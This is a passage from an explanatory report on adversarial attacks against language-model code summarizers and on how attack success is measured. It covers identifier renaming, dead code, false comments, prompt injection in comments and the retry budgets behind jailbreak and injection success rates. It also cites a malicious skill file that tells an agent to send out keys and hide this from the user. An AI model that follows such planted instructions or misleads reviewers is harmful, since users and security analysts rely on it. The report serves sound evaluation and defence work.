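# Adversarial attacks on code summarizers built on language models, and how their success is measured

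## What a code summarizer reads and what an attacker can change

A code summarizer is a model that takes source code and returns a plain-language description of what the code does. Programmers use summarizers to document software and review changes to it, and security analysts use them to decide which suspicious files to examine more closely. The person reading the summary often doesn't know the person who wrote the code, who may want the summary to be wrong. In an adversarial attack on a summarizer, the attacker changes the code, or text around it, so that the program runs as before but the summary omits something or contains a falsehood. Researchers call such a change a *perturbation*.

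The literature review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) lists a 2020 attack on models that predict function names and a 2021 attack that also covered code summarizers.

### What comes out, and who relies on it

The shortest summaries come from method-name prediction, in which the model receives the body of a function and supplies a name of a word or two. Research on summarization proper mostly asks for a sentence or so about a single function. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) reviews 29 studies and describes the function as the most studied unit, though models also summarize classes, whole files, repositories and the changes between two versions of a program. The uses it lists include documentation, helping new team members learn the code, code review, defect analysis and commit messages (the notes that accompany a change). In most of these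 uses, a bad summary wastes some of a colleague's time. Code review is riskier because the reviewer may be the last person to look at a stranger's contribution before it is merged.

Malware triage, the quick sorting of files into those worth an analyst's attention and those that can wait, is even riskier. In April 2023, VirusTotal, a Google service that runs uploaded files through many antivirus engines, launched a summarizer called Code Insight. At first it handled only a subset of PowerShell scripts, and it read the content of each file but not the antivirus results (VirusTotal, 2023). The company's examples included a credential stealer that no engine had caught and a harmless installer that nine engines had flagged. The company also thought attackers would very likely develop ways around the tool. VirusTotal's *Uncovering a Colombian Malware Campaign with AI Code Analysis* (2025) reports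 that, two years after the launch, Code Insight exposed a campaign that antivirus engines had missed, which used SVG image files to impersonate the Colombian justice system.

A version for compiled programs returns a short "summary" and a longer "description" of each function. According to VirusTotal's *Integrating Code Insight into Reverse Engineering Workflows* (2025), the analyst can use this answer to discard a function as irrelevant. The model receives the answers that the analyst accepts as context for later functions, so a false summary that the analyst fails to catch could affect later ones. VirusTotal warns that the output may contain errors or omit relevant details.

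In 2026 software began to act directly on the answer. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and extend with third-party packages called skills. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported that by early February Code Insight had analysed more than 3,016 skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds of them. According to OpenClaw, skills that Code Insight judges "benign" are approved automatically, so an attacker who misleads the model may not have to get past a human reviewer. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) proposes another system in which software uses the summary. A model writes a description of a software tool from the tool's code, and an AI application reads such descriptions to choose its tools.

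### Two channels in the code, one stream into the model

Take a short Python function that saves a user's settings and also sends a copy of them elsewhere:

```python
def save_settings(settings, path):
    # Keep the user's settings between sessions
    text = json.dumps(settings)
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        f.write(text)
    requests.post(REMOTE_ADDRESS, data=text)
```

A correct summary would be: "Writes the settings to a file and sends a copy to a remote address."

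When the function runs, Python converts the settings to text, writes the text to a file and sends it over the network. The comment, which is the line that begins with a hash sign, has no effect on any of this. Neither does the choice of the words `settings` and `text`, which Python uses only as labels. An *identifier* is a name that the programmer chose for a variable, function, parameter or field. Most of what a human reader learns at first glance comes from identifiers and comments, but here they describe only half of what the function does.

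*NatGen* (2022) distinguishes a formal channel, which compilers and interpreters use, from a natural channel of names and comments, which people rely on to understand code. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) calls these channels algorithmic and explanatory, and reports that identifiers make up almost 70% of the characters in code. An attacker who may change only names can therefore rewrite a large part of the text, although names from outside libraries must stay the same. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) makes the same distinction by audience, since a program has both machine and human readers, while ordinary prose has only human readers.

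A language model reads both the formal channel and the words meant for people as text, and its summary can depend heavily on those words. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave a program that plays Minesweeper to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With the original names, the model identified the game and its winning conditions. After the researchers obscured the variable and method names but left the structure unchanged, it described grid updates line by line and never mentioned a game.

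People also rely on names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which misleading landmarks in code gave programmers a false first impression. Malware authors know this, and one OpenClaw skill that VirusTotal analyzed started its backdoor from a function named `warmup`, which sounds like routine preparation.

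The way a summarizer receives its input adds a further weakness. Farjana and colleagues write the process as

S = f(P(C)),

where C is the code, P the step that builds a prompt around it, f the model and S the summary. In the simplest case P puts an instruction, such as a request to summarize, in front of the code. The model then gets instruction, comments, names and statements as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Python separates comments from statements by fixed rules before anything runs. A language model has only the patterns it learned in training to tell them apart, and nothing enforces those patterns. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers against assuming a robust boundary between their own instructions and untrusted content in the same prompt,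 because current models do not enforce one. *Prompt injection* is text, placed in the material a model reads, that the model treats as an instruction. A comment is an obvious place to put it.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker controls, what they know and which rules they must follow. An attacker targeting a code summarizer controls the code C. They might publish a package, contribute to an open-source project or write malware, and in each case they can edit every line before the summarizer reads it. They cannot change the model f or the instruction in P, except in attacks on the training data. Their goal is to find altered code C′ that runs like C but gets a wrong summary, f(P(C′)).

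Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and look at outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. White-box attacks on code models mostly use gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. An attacker without white-box access can build the attack against one model and use it on another. This is called a *transfer attack*.

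Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, describe a black-box setting in unusual detail. Their attacker can query the model freely, and sees confidence scores if the model is a classifier but only the finished text if it is a summarizer. The VirusTotal service for compiled code offers a similar view to anyone with an access key. The experiment also requires a reference summary against which to score every attempt, so Duan and colleagues describe their aim as controlled testing rather than evasion of a live service. For summaries, this requirement is more realistic than it may seem, because an attacker who hides an upload in a settings function already knows what an honest description would contain.

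The attacker's main constraint is that the program must keep working. A *behaviour-preserving edit* leaves a program that still compiles and gives the same results on the same inputs. Malware authors need such edits because broken malware is useless. Experimenters need them too, because if an edit changed what the program does, a changed summary might be correct.

Renaming is usually the safest edit, provided that the new name replaces the old one everywhere. But in `save_settings`, changing the parameter `path` to `target` would break any other part of the program that passes the value by name. Shen and colleagues exclude cases in which a name can affect how the program finds something at run time or interacts with anything outside it. They also check that the program's syntax tree, the grammatical structure a parser produces from the code, is identical apart from the renamed words.

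Other edits are harder to verify. Duan and colleagues require that altered code parse, that renaming respect each variable's scope, and that edits stay local and not intentionally change relevant behaviour. But most of their samples are isolated fragments that cannot run on their own, and they executed altered programs only for part of a separate task, vulnerability detection. For summarization they rely on static checks, similarity scores and human judgement, and they do not claim to have proved that behaviour stayed the same.

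Many researchers add that the result should look natural. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the two channels here as well, arguing that an adversarial program should keep its meaning for the machine and also have names that a programmer might plausibly choose. This matters more when a person reviews the code, because a human reviewer would stop at a nonsense name, whereas an automatic approval system might not.

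### Four ways for a summary to go wrong

The settings function can suffer four kinds of corrupted output.

| Outcome | What the summarizer might return |
|---|---|
| Omission | "Writes the settings to a file." |
| Invention | "Encrypts the settings, writes them to a file and sends a copy to a remote address." |
| Replacement by a false purpose | "Checks the settings for errors and reports the result." |
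| Refusal | A statement that the model cannot describe this code. |

For someone who wants the upload to go unnoticed, omission is the most useful of these. Every word of the summary is true, so a reader who checks it against the code line by line finds nothing to correct. Real malware has the same shape as the example. VirusTotal found an OpenClaw skill that really does fetch weather data and, along the way, sends the user's secret keys to an outside address; "fetches weather data" would be an accurate and dangerous summary of it. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, describe a skill file that asks for the omission outright. It directs an AI agent to send out keys under the guise of maintenance and advises it not to mention this to the user. (Those lines address the agent that would carry out the skill. Code Insight, reading the same file, reported the theft.)

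An invented feature, such as encryption here, can reassure the reader even when the rest of the summary is right. Replacement omits the real function altogether. Shen and colleagues show a case in which a summary by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, followed misleading identifiers although they conflicted with the code. Refusal gives the reader no false information, and a careful analyst would find it suspicious, so it helps an attacker mainly where software treats a missing summary like a clean one. In the terms of Vassilev and colleagues, refusal is closest to an availability breakdown, in which users lose access to a system's output. The other three outcomes are integrity violations, in which the output serves the attacker's ends.

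The line-by-line account of the Minesweeper program fits none of the four categories neatly. Omission is the closest, because the account leaves out the program's purpose, but such an account can list every operation correctly.

### Kinds of attack, and the terms for measuring them

The simplest attacks rename identifiers, either to meaningless placeholders or to words that suggest a different task. Attackers can also insert *dead code*, statements that never run or that run without affecting the result, rewrite a loop in another form, or reorder statements that do not depend on each other. Mu and colleagues sort such edits by whether they change single tokens, statements or larger structures. Another attack changes one small detail of a familiar algorithm so that the program behaves differently, in the hope that the model will still describe the textbook version. False comments and descriptions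 change only the natural-language text. Prompt injection puts instructions to the model in that text, and some malware authors have already aimed such instructions at AI scanners. An attacker with access to training data can plant examples that teach the model to give a false answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the code.

An *untargeted attack* succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a *targeted attack* succeeds only if the model gives a particular one, such as the claim that `save_settings` checks for errors. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds, usually counted only over inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified inputs on which the model's output is correct. Because any change to the code may slightly change a model's output, a careful experiment also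 includes a *control edit*, a harmless change of the same kind and size as the attack. If the attack renames `text` to something misleading, the control might rename it to `content`.

Checking whether a prose summary is correct takes work, so researchers often use a *judge model*, a language model that decides whether another model's output is correct. Many instead score something simpler than a summary, such as a predicted function name, a prediction of the program's output, or a verdict of safe or unsafe. These results are only indirect evidence about summaries, because a model could label the settings function safe and still mention the upload when asked what the function does.

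## How attack success rate is calculated and how it relates to clean accuracy

Attacks are easiest to score when the model answers with a label, because a label is either right or wrong. In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) set up method-name prediction this way. Instead of having a language model write a summary, they asked it to pick each Python function's name from a list of 500 that included the right one. They drew the other 499 names at random from about 14,000 because the full set would not fit into GPT-3.5's prompt.

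### From wrong answers to a rate

Zhang and colleagues began with a small, specialised seq2seq model with 48 million parameters. They took 1,000 functions that this model named correctly and perturbed up to five places in each by renaming identifiers, adding dead code and making similar edits chosen to mislead the model. They then tested five much larger models on the perturbed functions, which makes this a transfer attack.

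Let S be the set of 1,000 unmodified functions. For a model M, let S_M be the functions in S that M names correctly before the attack. Then

ASR = Wrong(S_M after perturbation) / |S_M|,

where |S_M| is the number of functions in S_M, and Wrong counts those that M misnames once they carry the perturbation. Functions that M misnames from the start stay out of the calculation, because a second wrong answer would be no evidence that the attack did anything.

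The table gives the results, which are now history: the large models all date from 2023. The last two columns follow from the percentages.

| Model | Clean accuracy on S | ASR | Correct before attack | Still correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | 100% | 44.76% | 1,000 | about 552 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 29.49% | 607 | 428 |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 21.04% | 670 | 529 |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 47.4% | 25.11% | 474 | 355 |
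| Claude-2 | 59.6% | 22.99% | 596 | 459 |
| CodeLlama | 9% | 53.33% | 90 | 42 |

GPT-4 named 670 functions correctly before the attack. The attack made 141 of those answers (21.04%) incorrect, leaving 529 correct. The later conference paper, *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), repeats these figures.

The small model's clean accuracy is 100% by construction, because S contains only functions that it named correctly. On the whole dataset, it was right only about 25% of the time. GPT-4's clean accuracy of 67% is also measured on S, whose functions may be easier than Python functions in general. The 500-name list made the task easier too. Zhang and colleagues argue that anything that helps the model answer correctly also makes it harder to mislead, so they call their ASRs a lower bound. The ASRs may not be a lower bound, however,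 because a shorter list also brings into S_M some functions that the model would have misnamed with the full list, and these shaky correct answers may be the easiest to overturn.

Meta's CodeLlama did badly for a different reason. It tended to explain the code at length when the prompt asked for a single word. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word, but CodeLlama still scored only 9%, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions from its results.

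### Accuracy under attack

The 529 functions that GPT-4 still named correctly are 52.9% of S. This figure is the *accuracy under attack*, or post-attack accuracy. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which covers attacks on ordinary text, uses it to measure effectiveness, with a lower value meaning a stronger attack. If the model always answers, and its earlier mistakes remain mistakes, the two rates are linked:

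accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

For GPT-4 that is 0.67 × 0.7896, or 0.529. This assumes that the model's earlier mistakes remain mistakes after the edit. Zhang and colleagues did not test this assumption, since they perturbed only functions that the model had named correctly, and an edit might accidentally turn a wrong answer into a right one.

By this calculation, GPT-4 fails on 471 of the 1,000 functions, and 330 of those failures occur without any attack. ASR excludes those 330, which is sensible for studying the attack, but both kinds of failure affect anyone who relies on the answers.

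ASRs for different models are hard to compare because each is calculated on a different S_M. Suppose model A names 50 easy functions correctly and the attack flips 5 of them, for an ASR of 10%. Model B names the same 50 correctly, plus 30 hard ones, and the attack flips the same 5 easy functions and 15 of the hard ones. B's ASR is 20 out of 80, or 25%, even though the two models are equally robust on the 50 functions they share. B also still names 60 functions correctly under attack, compared with 45 for A. Researchers can avoid this problem by also reporting ASR on the functions that every model named correctly before the attack, alongside each model's accuracy under attack.

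A recent experiment on safe-or-unsafe verdicts shows how far the measures can diverge. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, attacked models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code. They used 5,000 vulnerable functions and counted a success when the model changed a correct "vulnerable" to "benign" under at least one of five kinds of edit. These are three of their six models, all attacked with text optimised on another model:

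| Model | Flagged before attack | ASR | Percentage points lost | Still flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 99.38% | 22.28 | 0.14% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04% | 87.72% | 86.88 | 12.16% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 44.04% | 32.42 | 41.20% |

Qwen is the weakest of the three models by attack success rate. It loses the fewest percentage points of accuracy, but only because it found so few of the flaws before the attack. Accuracy under attack counts the functions a model still gets right, which is about 7 of the 5,000 for Qwen and about 2,060 for GPT-5-mini.

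Even that is incomplete, because all 5,000 functions were vulnerable. A detector that flagged everything would have perfect clean accuracy and an ASR of zero, but it would be useless. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 54% of safe functions, and that CodeAstra, an open model specialised in finding vulnerabilities, wrongly flagged 70%. Clean accuracy therefore has to be measured on harmless code as well. This would also expose a summarizer that mentions a network upload in every summary, whether or not the code performs one.

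### How precise the rate is

CodeLlama's ASR of 53.33% comes from 48 wrong answers on 90 functions. With so few inputs, a different draw of functions could have given a noticeably different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if researchers repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a rate p measured on n inputs, the usual approximation is

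p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For CodeLlama this gives about 10 points either way, or roughly 43% to 63%. GPT-4's 670 inputs give a much narrower range, from 18% to 24%. This overlaps with Claude-2's range of about 20% to 26%, so the experiment doesn't establish whether GPT-4 or Claude-2 was harder to mislead, although GPT-4 has the lower ASR in the table.

The formula accounts for chance in which functions were sampled but not for chance in how the attack was built, which can matter more. Sun and colleagues optimised one of their renaming attacks three times, each time from a different set of ten functions. Against CodeAstra the ASR averaged 80.7%, with a spread of 9.1 points. CodeAstra had flagged 3,454 functions before the attack, so the formula would give a margin of little more than one point. Duan and colleagues also ran each of their attacks three times, and compared them with rival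 attacks input by input before calling any difference significant.

### When the model may decline to answer

Zhang and colleagues also let the models answer "I don't know". They had first tried asking for a probability with each name, but the stated confidence was unreliable. For one function, a model would give the same name every time while its stated confidence varied. For another, it would keep changing the name while its stated confidence stayed high.

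With the option to abstain, GPT-3.5's ASR fell from 29.49% to 6.43%. This drop does not establish a large gain in robustness, because the model abstained on about 505 (83.2%) of the 607 attacked functions in its S_M. It misnamed 39 and named 63 correctly, so 38% of the names it gave were wrong. Without the option, it had named 428 correctly under the same attack.

The ASR fell because the formula counts only wrong answers, not abstentions. GPT-3.5 also abstained on 27.8% of functions in unmodified code, and its accuracy there dropped from 60.7% to 40.6%. The ASR's denominator is the 607 functions that GPT-3.5 named correctly when it had to choose. With the option to abstain, it named only 406 of all 1,000 functions correctly, so the denominator includes at least 201 functions that it no longer named correctly even before the attack.

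The distortion was greatest for CodeLlama, whose ASR fell from 53.33% to 1.11% (one wrong answer) while it abstained on 82 of 90 attacked functions. GPT-4 never abstained, and its ASR stayed at about 22%.

As with refusals, whether an abstention should count as a success for the attacker depends on whether a person or a program acts on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a burst of abstentions might help detect an attack. Sun and colleagues counted refusals and unreadable answers as resistance to the attack, but more than 99.9% of the answers in their experiment were valid, so the rule hardly affected the result. It is safest to report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, for both clean and attacked code.

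### Retries and the attacker's budget

Suppose an attack on one function works 10% of the time, and the attacker can try five times. If the tries are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of at least one success is 41%. In general, K independent tries with success probability p succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rate (ASR) usually measures the share of goals achieved at least once, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. If 50 attempts on one function produce one false answer, the function counts as a success and the 49 failures are ignored. An attack that rarely works on a single try can therefore have a high ASR when it gets many tries. Their examples come from jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model comply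 with requests it should refuse. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, a new method had an ASR of 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method could select from 392 responses per request while the older one had only one. With 392 independent tries, an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

The ASR after several tries cannot be calculated from the one-try rate alone, because that rate is an average that hides differences between inputs. If an attack always works on 10% of functions and never works on the others, its ASR is 10% after one try and still 10% after five. If it instead has a 10% chance of working on every function at each try, its ASR is also 10% after one try but 41% after five.

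Real results fall between the two. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of Anthropic's late-2025 model by the security firm Gray Swan. A strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a similar test on an agent running an older Anthropic model. Repeating each of five attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance, 25 failures in a row would have been almost impossible.

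Trying several kinds of edit also gives an attack more chances to succeed. The five kinds that Sun and colleagues used against GPT-5-mini had individual ASRs between 10.6% and 28.1%, but for 44% of the functions, at least one of the five worked. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) count a success if any of ten types of false comment changes the verdict within five rounds of revision, which allows up to 60 attempts on each function.

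An ASR should be reported with its query budget and an explanation of how queries were counted. Duan and colleagues divide all the queries sent to the target model by the number of inputs attacked. *RL-ATTACK* also reports average queries to the target, but excludes those its attacker made to offline models during training. This distinction matters in practice because an attacker who can test drafts of a malicious `save_settings` on their own copy of the summarizer may need only one submission to the real one.

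The budget should also include other limits, such as Zhang and colleagues' limit of five places to edit, and the work of fitting the attack to the model. When CAISI's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks for the model they were testing, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81% for the best new one, on tasks they had not used to develop the attacks.

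### Would a harmless change have done the same?

Language models can give different answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues noticed some variation even at a temperature of zero (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word). This affects the denominator, since S_M can include lucky guesses. If a model always gets 600 functions right and has a 50% chance of getting each of another 100 right, one run will put about 650 functions in S_M, and a second run will get about 25 of those wrong. An edit made between the runs would therefore appear to have an ASR of nearly 4% even if it had no effect.

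In practice, the set of correct answers can change between experiments. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested a detector called VulTrial on the same 125 vulnerable functions in two experiments. Without any attack, it correctly flagged 105 of them in the first and 98 in the second.

To measure how much of an ASR comes from repetition alone, researchers can query the model with the unmodified input as many times as the attacker gets to try. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 supposedly harmful requests and Llama 2, an older Meta model. With 50 tries per request at a high temperature and no jailbreak, the model complied with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, though with a different judge of success. The same check would be useful for GPT-5-mini's 44% ASR, since Sun and colleagues could not fix that model's sampling settings and the model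 had five chances to give a different verdict on each function.

An experiment needs a control edit to measure the effect of an ordinary harmless edit, which repetition alone can't measure. In one test, Sun and colleagues inserted an optimised string into a comment and changed 91.5% of the correct verdicts. Random text of the same length in the same position changed 13.2%. The difference of about 78 points is good evidence that the content of the string mattered.

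The renaming results are less clear. Random new names changed 7% to 30% of verdicts, depending on the model. Names optimised on one model and transferred to the others changed 1.3% to 34.7%. Without the random names as a control, a reader might credit the optimisation with an effect that almost any renaming could have had.

Sun and colleagues also applied their edits to 500 safe functions, and every function that a model had classified as benign stayed benign. This shows that the edits do not change verdicts in both directions. It is weaker evidence than the random text because the attack pushes the model towards "benign", which was already the verdict for these functions.

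Zhang and colleagues compared perturbed functions only with unmodified ones, so their ASRs include any effect that five harmless edits would have had. When they changed the prompt to test a defence, GPT-4 misnamed about 8% of the unmodified functions it had previously named correctly, which gives a rough idea of how easily its answers changed.

### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

Zhang and colleagues ran an untargeted attack, which succeeded if the model output any of 499 wrong names. A targeted attack would have succeeded only if the model output one chosen wrong name. If a perturbation made the model pick at random from all 500 names, the untargeted ASR would be 99.8% and the targeted ASR 0.2%.

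When a task has only two labels, a wrong answer can only be the other label, but the direction of the error still matters. Duan and colleagues attacked CodeBERT, a small code model, on vulnerability detection. They changed 99.23% of its correct "vulnerable" predictions and 98.50% of its correct "benign" ones. Someone hiding a flaw wants the first kind of error, while the second only raises a false alarm. The model's clean accuracy was only 63.76%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing, so these high ASRs show how easily a weak classifier's predictions can be changed and are poor evidence about stronger classifiers.

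A targeted ASR needs a further baseline, because the model may give the attacker's preferred answer without any attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies triggers planted during training, measures how often the target behaviour appears on clean inputs. For classifiers, it also excludes inputs that already receive the target label. In tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, it defines ASR as one minus the refusal rate, without requiring that the model first answer a clean version correctly.

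The choice of denominator can change the reported ASR considerably. Suppose an attacker wants summaries to omit a network upload, and tests 100 programs that contain one. The summarizer omits the upload from 30 summaries before the attack and from 50 afterwards, including the original 30. The ASR is 50% over all 100 programs, but 29% (20 out of 70) over the programs whose uploads the summarizer mentioned before the attack.

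### What a reported rate has to include

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they publish. Readers usually cannot repair this afterwards unless the researchers kept detailed records of individual attempts. A usable report states at least six things, filled in here for GPT-4's 21.04%:

| Item | GPT-4 in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues |
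|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong name from a list of 500 |
| Denominator | The 670 functions that GPT-4 named correctly, out of 1,000 that a small model had also named correctly |
| Budget | One perturbed version of each function, with up to five edited places, built against the small model |
| Control | Unmodified code only, with no harmless edits for comparison |
| Clean accuracy | 67%, falling to 52.9% under attack |
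| Abstentions | No option to abstain in the main test; GPT-4 never abstained when it had one |

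## How to tell whether a free-text summary is wrong

A program can check a function name picked from a list against the correct one, but a free-text summary has no single correct answer. Many different sentences describe `save_settings` correctly. A sentence can also be right about the file and wrong about the upload, or contain nothing false but omit the upload. Researchers therefore have to define a wrong summary before they can count wrong summaries. Their definitions differ widely, and some of the resulting "success rates" are poor evidence that any summary became false.

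### Overlap with a reference summary

The usual shortcut is to compare the model's summary with a reference, in most datasets the comment that the original developer wrote. The most common measure is BLEU, which researchers borrowed from machine translation. It takes every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the new summary and finds what share of them also occur in the reference. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, then

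BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B is a penalty for short summaries. It equals 1 if the summary is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the summary. Scores run from 0 to 1, but most papers, like this report, multiply them by 100.

Suppose the reference for `save_settings` is "Writes the settings to a file and sends a copy to a remote address." Here are two other summaries of the function:

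| Summary | True? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "Stores user preferences on disk, then uploads them elsewhere." | Yes | 0 |
| "Writes the settings to a file and never sends a copy to a remote address." | No | 80 |

The first summary shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero. The second adds only the word "never", which reverses the most important part, but it still matches the reference on 14 of 15 words, 12 of 14 pairs, 10 of 13 triples and 8 of 12 runs of four. The summary with an omission, "Writes the settings to a file", scores 26, between the other two, because all its word runs match and only the length penalty lowers its score.

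The reference summary may also be poor. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues had people rate summaries of Java functions from 1 to 5 for content adequacy. The developers' comments averaged 2.97, while summaries by GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, averaged 4.68. When the developer's comment is the reference, a summary that improves on it will usually get a lower BLEU score.

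Farjana and colleagues found that 22 of the 29 studies in their review reported BLEU or a similar overlap score, and only three used a measure based on meaning. Older models learned to imitate developers' comments, so a large drop in BLEU over thousands of functions shows that an attack disrupted their output, but not whether the new summaries were false, vague or just worded differently.

### Three definitions of success

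Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, built an attack called ACCENT that renames up to two or three identifiers per function. For each identifier, ACCENT takes the five names from the rest of the dataset that programmers use in the most similar contexts, tries each one, and keeps the one that lowers BLEU the most. It then ranks the identifiers by this loss and by how closely each relates to the program as a whole, and renames those at the top. Single-letter names just get another letter at random. The researchers define

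success rate = [(BLEU before − BLEU after) / BLEU before] × (edited programs that compile / all edited programs).

ACCENT lowered the BLEU score of a Transformer model (the design behind today's language models) from 44.58 to 13.23 by renaming at most two identifiers per Java function. Since all of ACCENT's programs compiled, its success rate equals the relative loss in BLEU, 70.32%. The rate was 79.12% on Java and 61.39% on Python for CSCG, the most vulnerable of the five summarizers, and 7.55% on Java for Rencos, which looks up similar code to help it write a summary.

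None of these figures is a count of successes. If 100 summaries all start with the same score, a success rate of 50% could mean that every summary lost half its score or that 50 summaries lost everything. Multiplying by the share that compiles adds to the confusion. Random renaming cost the Transformer model 38.58% of its BLEU, but only 30.82% of the randomly renamed programs compiled, so its success rate was 11.89%. ACCENT looks six times as strong as random renaming by success rate, and less than twice as strong by BLEU loss. (Some of the random method's loss may come from the broken code itself.)

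Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, do count successes. Their attack succeeds on a function if

BLEU before − BLEU after ≥ φ,

where φ is a threshold that the attacker sets in advance. The attack hides each token from the model in turn to find the ones that most affect the output. CodeBERT proposes replacements for these, and the attack tries them until BLEU has dropped far enough. On PHP functions, it cut the BLEU of a CodeBERT summarizer from 19.76 to 10.88 and succeeded on 88.32% of inputs.

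The paper gives no value for φ, which makes that percentage hard to interpret. On Java, CodeBERT's average BLEU fell by only 2.96 points, yet the attack succeeded on 73.70% of inputs. If the failed attacks left scores unchanged on average, φ can't have been much above 4 points. By comparison, adding "never" in the table above lowers the score by 20 points. RoBERTa, a model trained mainly on ordinary text, lost more BLEU on Java than CodeBERT did (4.73 points), but the attack succeeded less often against it (50.14%), so which model looks weaker depends on the measure.

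CodeAttack may also replace keywords and operators. Three annotators checked a sample of the altered programs and found correct syntax in 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java ones and 76% of the Python ones. A program that no longer runs has no behaviour for a summary to describe. This is a problem even though, as Jha and Reddy reply, the models process code much as people read it, without compiling it.

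Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, set what looks like a much stricter rule. An attack succeeds only if

BLEU after = 0,

which they take to mean that the summary does not match the reference at all. They ran five attacks on 4,000 Java functions and three models from before the era of chatbots. The most effective, MHM, proposes random new names and accepts or rejects each by a sampling rule, for up to 100 rounds.

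| Attack | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM (random names, many rounds) | 93.80% | 87.11% | 90.76% |
| ACCENT (similar names) | 64.85% | 21.17% | 53.73% |
| Changes of coding style, including dead code | 29.97% | 6.71% | 14.45% |

Du and colleagues then built their own attack, BeamAttack, which groups identifiers by the type of statement they appear in and starts with the groups where renaming had worked best.

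A drop to a BLEU of zero is smaller than it sounds, because these models scored only between 15.36 and 18.75 on unaltered code. The researchers conclude that models are less robust when they summarize code than when they classify it, since the five attacks succeeded on 52% of summaries on average and on less than 25% of classifications. But these rates can't be compared directly, because success means a BLEU of zero for a summary and a flipped label for a classification, and there is no common scale for the two.

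Even when MHM could rename only a function and its parameters, it succeeded against CodeBERT on up to 88.81% of functions. This suggests that much of the effect may be a change in wording, since developers often reuse the words of a function's name in its comment. If an attacker renames `remove` to `delete`, a summarizer may well write "deletes" where the reference has "removes", which lowers BLEU without making the summary less true.

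The table shows how each of the three rules would score three possible summaries after an attack in an invented case. Before the attack, the summarizer reproduces the reference for `save_settings` exactly, so its BLEU is 100. The attacker's edit compiles, and φ is 30 points.

| Summary after the attack | BLEU | ACCENT's success rate | CodeAttack's rule | Rule of Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
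| True paraphrase ("Stores user preferences on disk…") | 0 | 100% | Success | Success |
| Omission ("Writes the settings to a file.") | 26 | 74% | Success | Failure |
| Denial ("…and never sends a copy…") | 80 | 20% | Failure | Failure |

Under every rule, the attack scores highest when the summary stays true and lowest when the summary denies the upload. This case is extreme, since few summarizers would change their whole vocabulary this way, but the same distortion occurs on a smaller scale whenever a new identifier leads the model to use a synonym.

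### Robustness and sensitivity

A summarizer can also serve as its own reference. If an edit leaves the program's behaviour alone, the summary should keep its meaning, and a model that manages this is *robust*. If an edit changes the behaviour, the summary should change too, and a model that manages that is *sensitive*. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, turn these ideas into averages:

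robustness = mean of sim(summary before, summary after), over behaviour-preserving edits;

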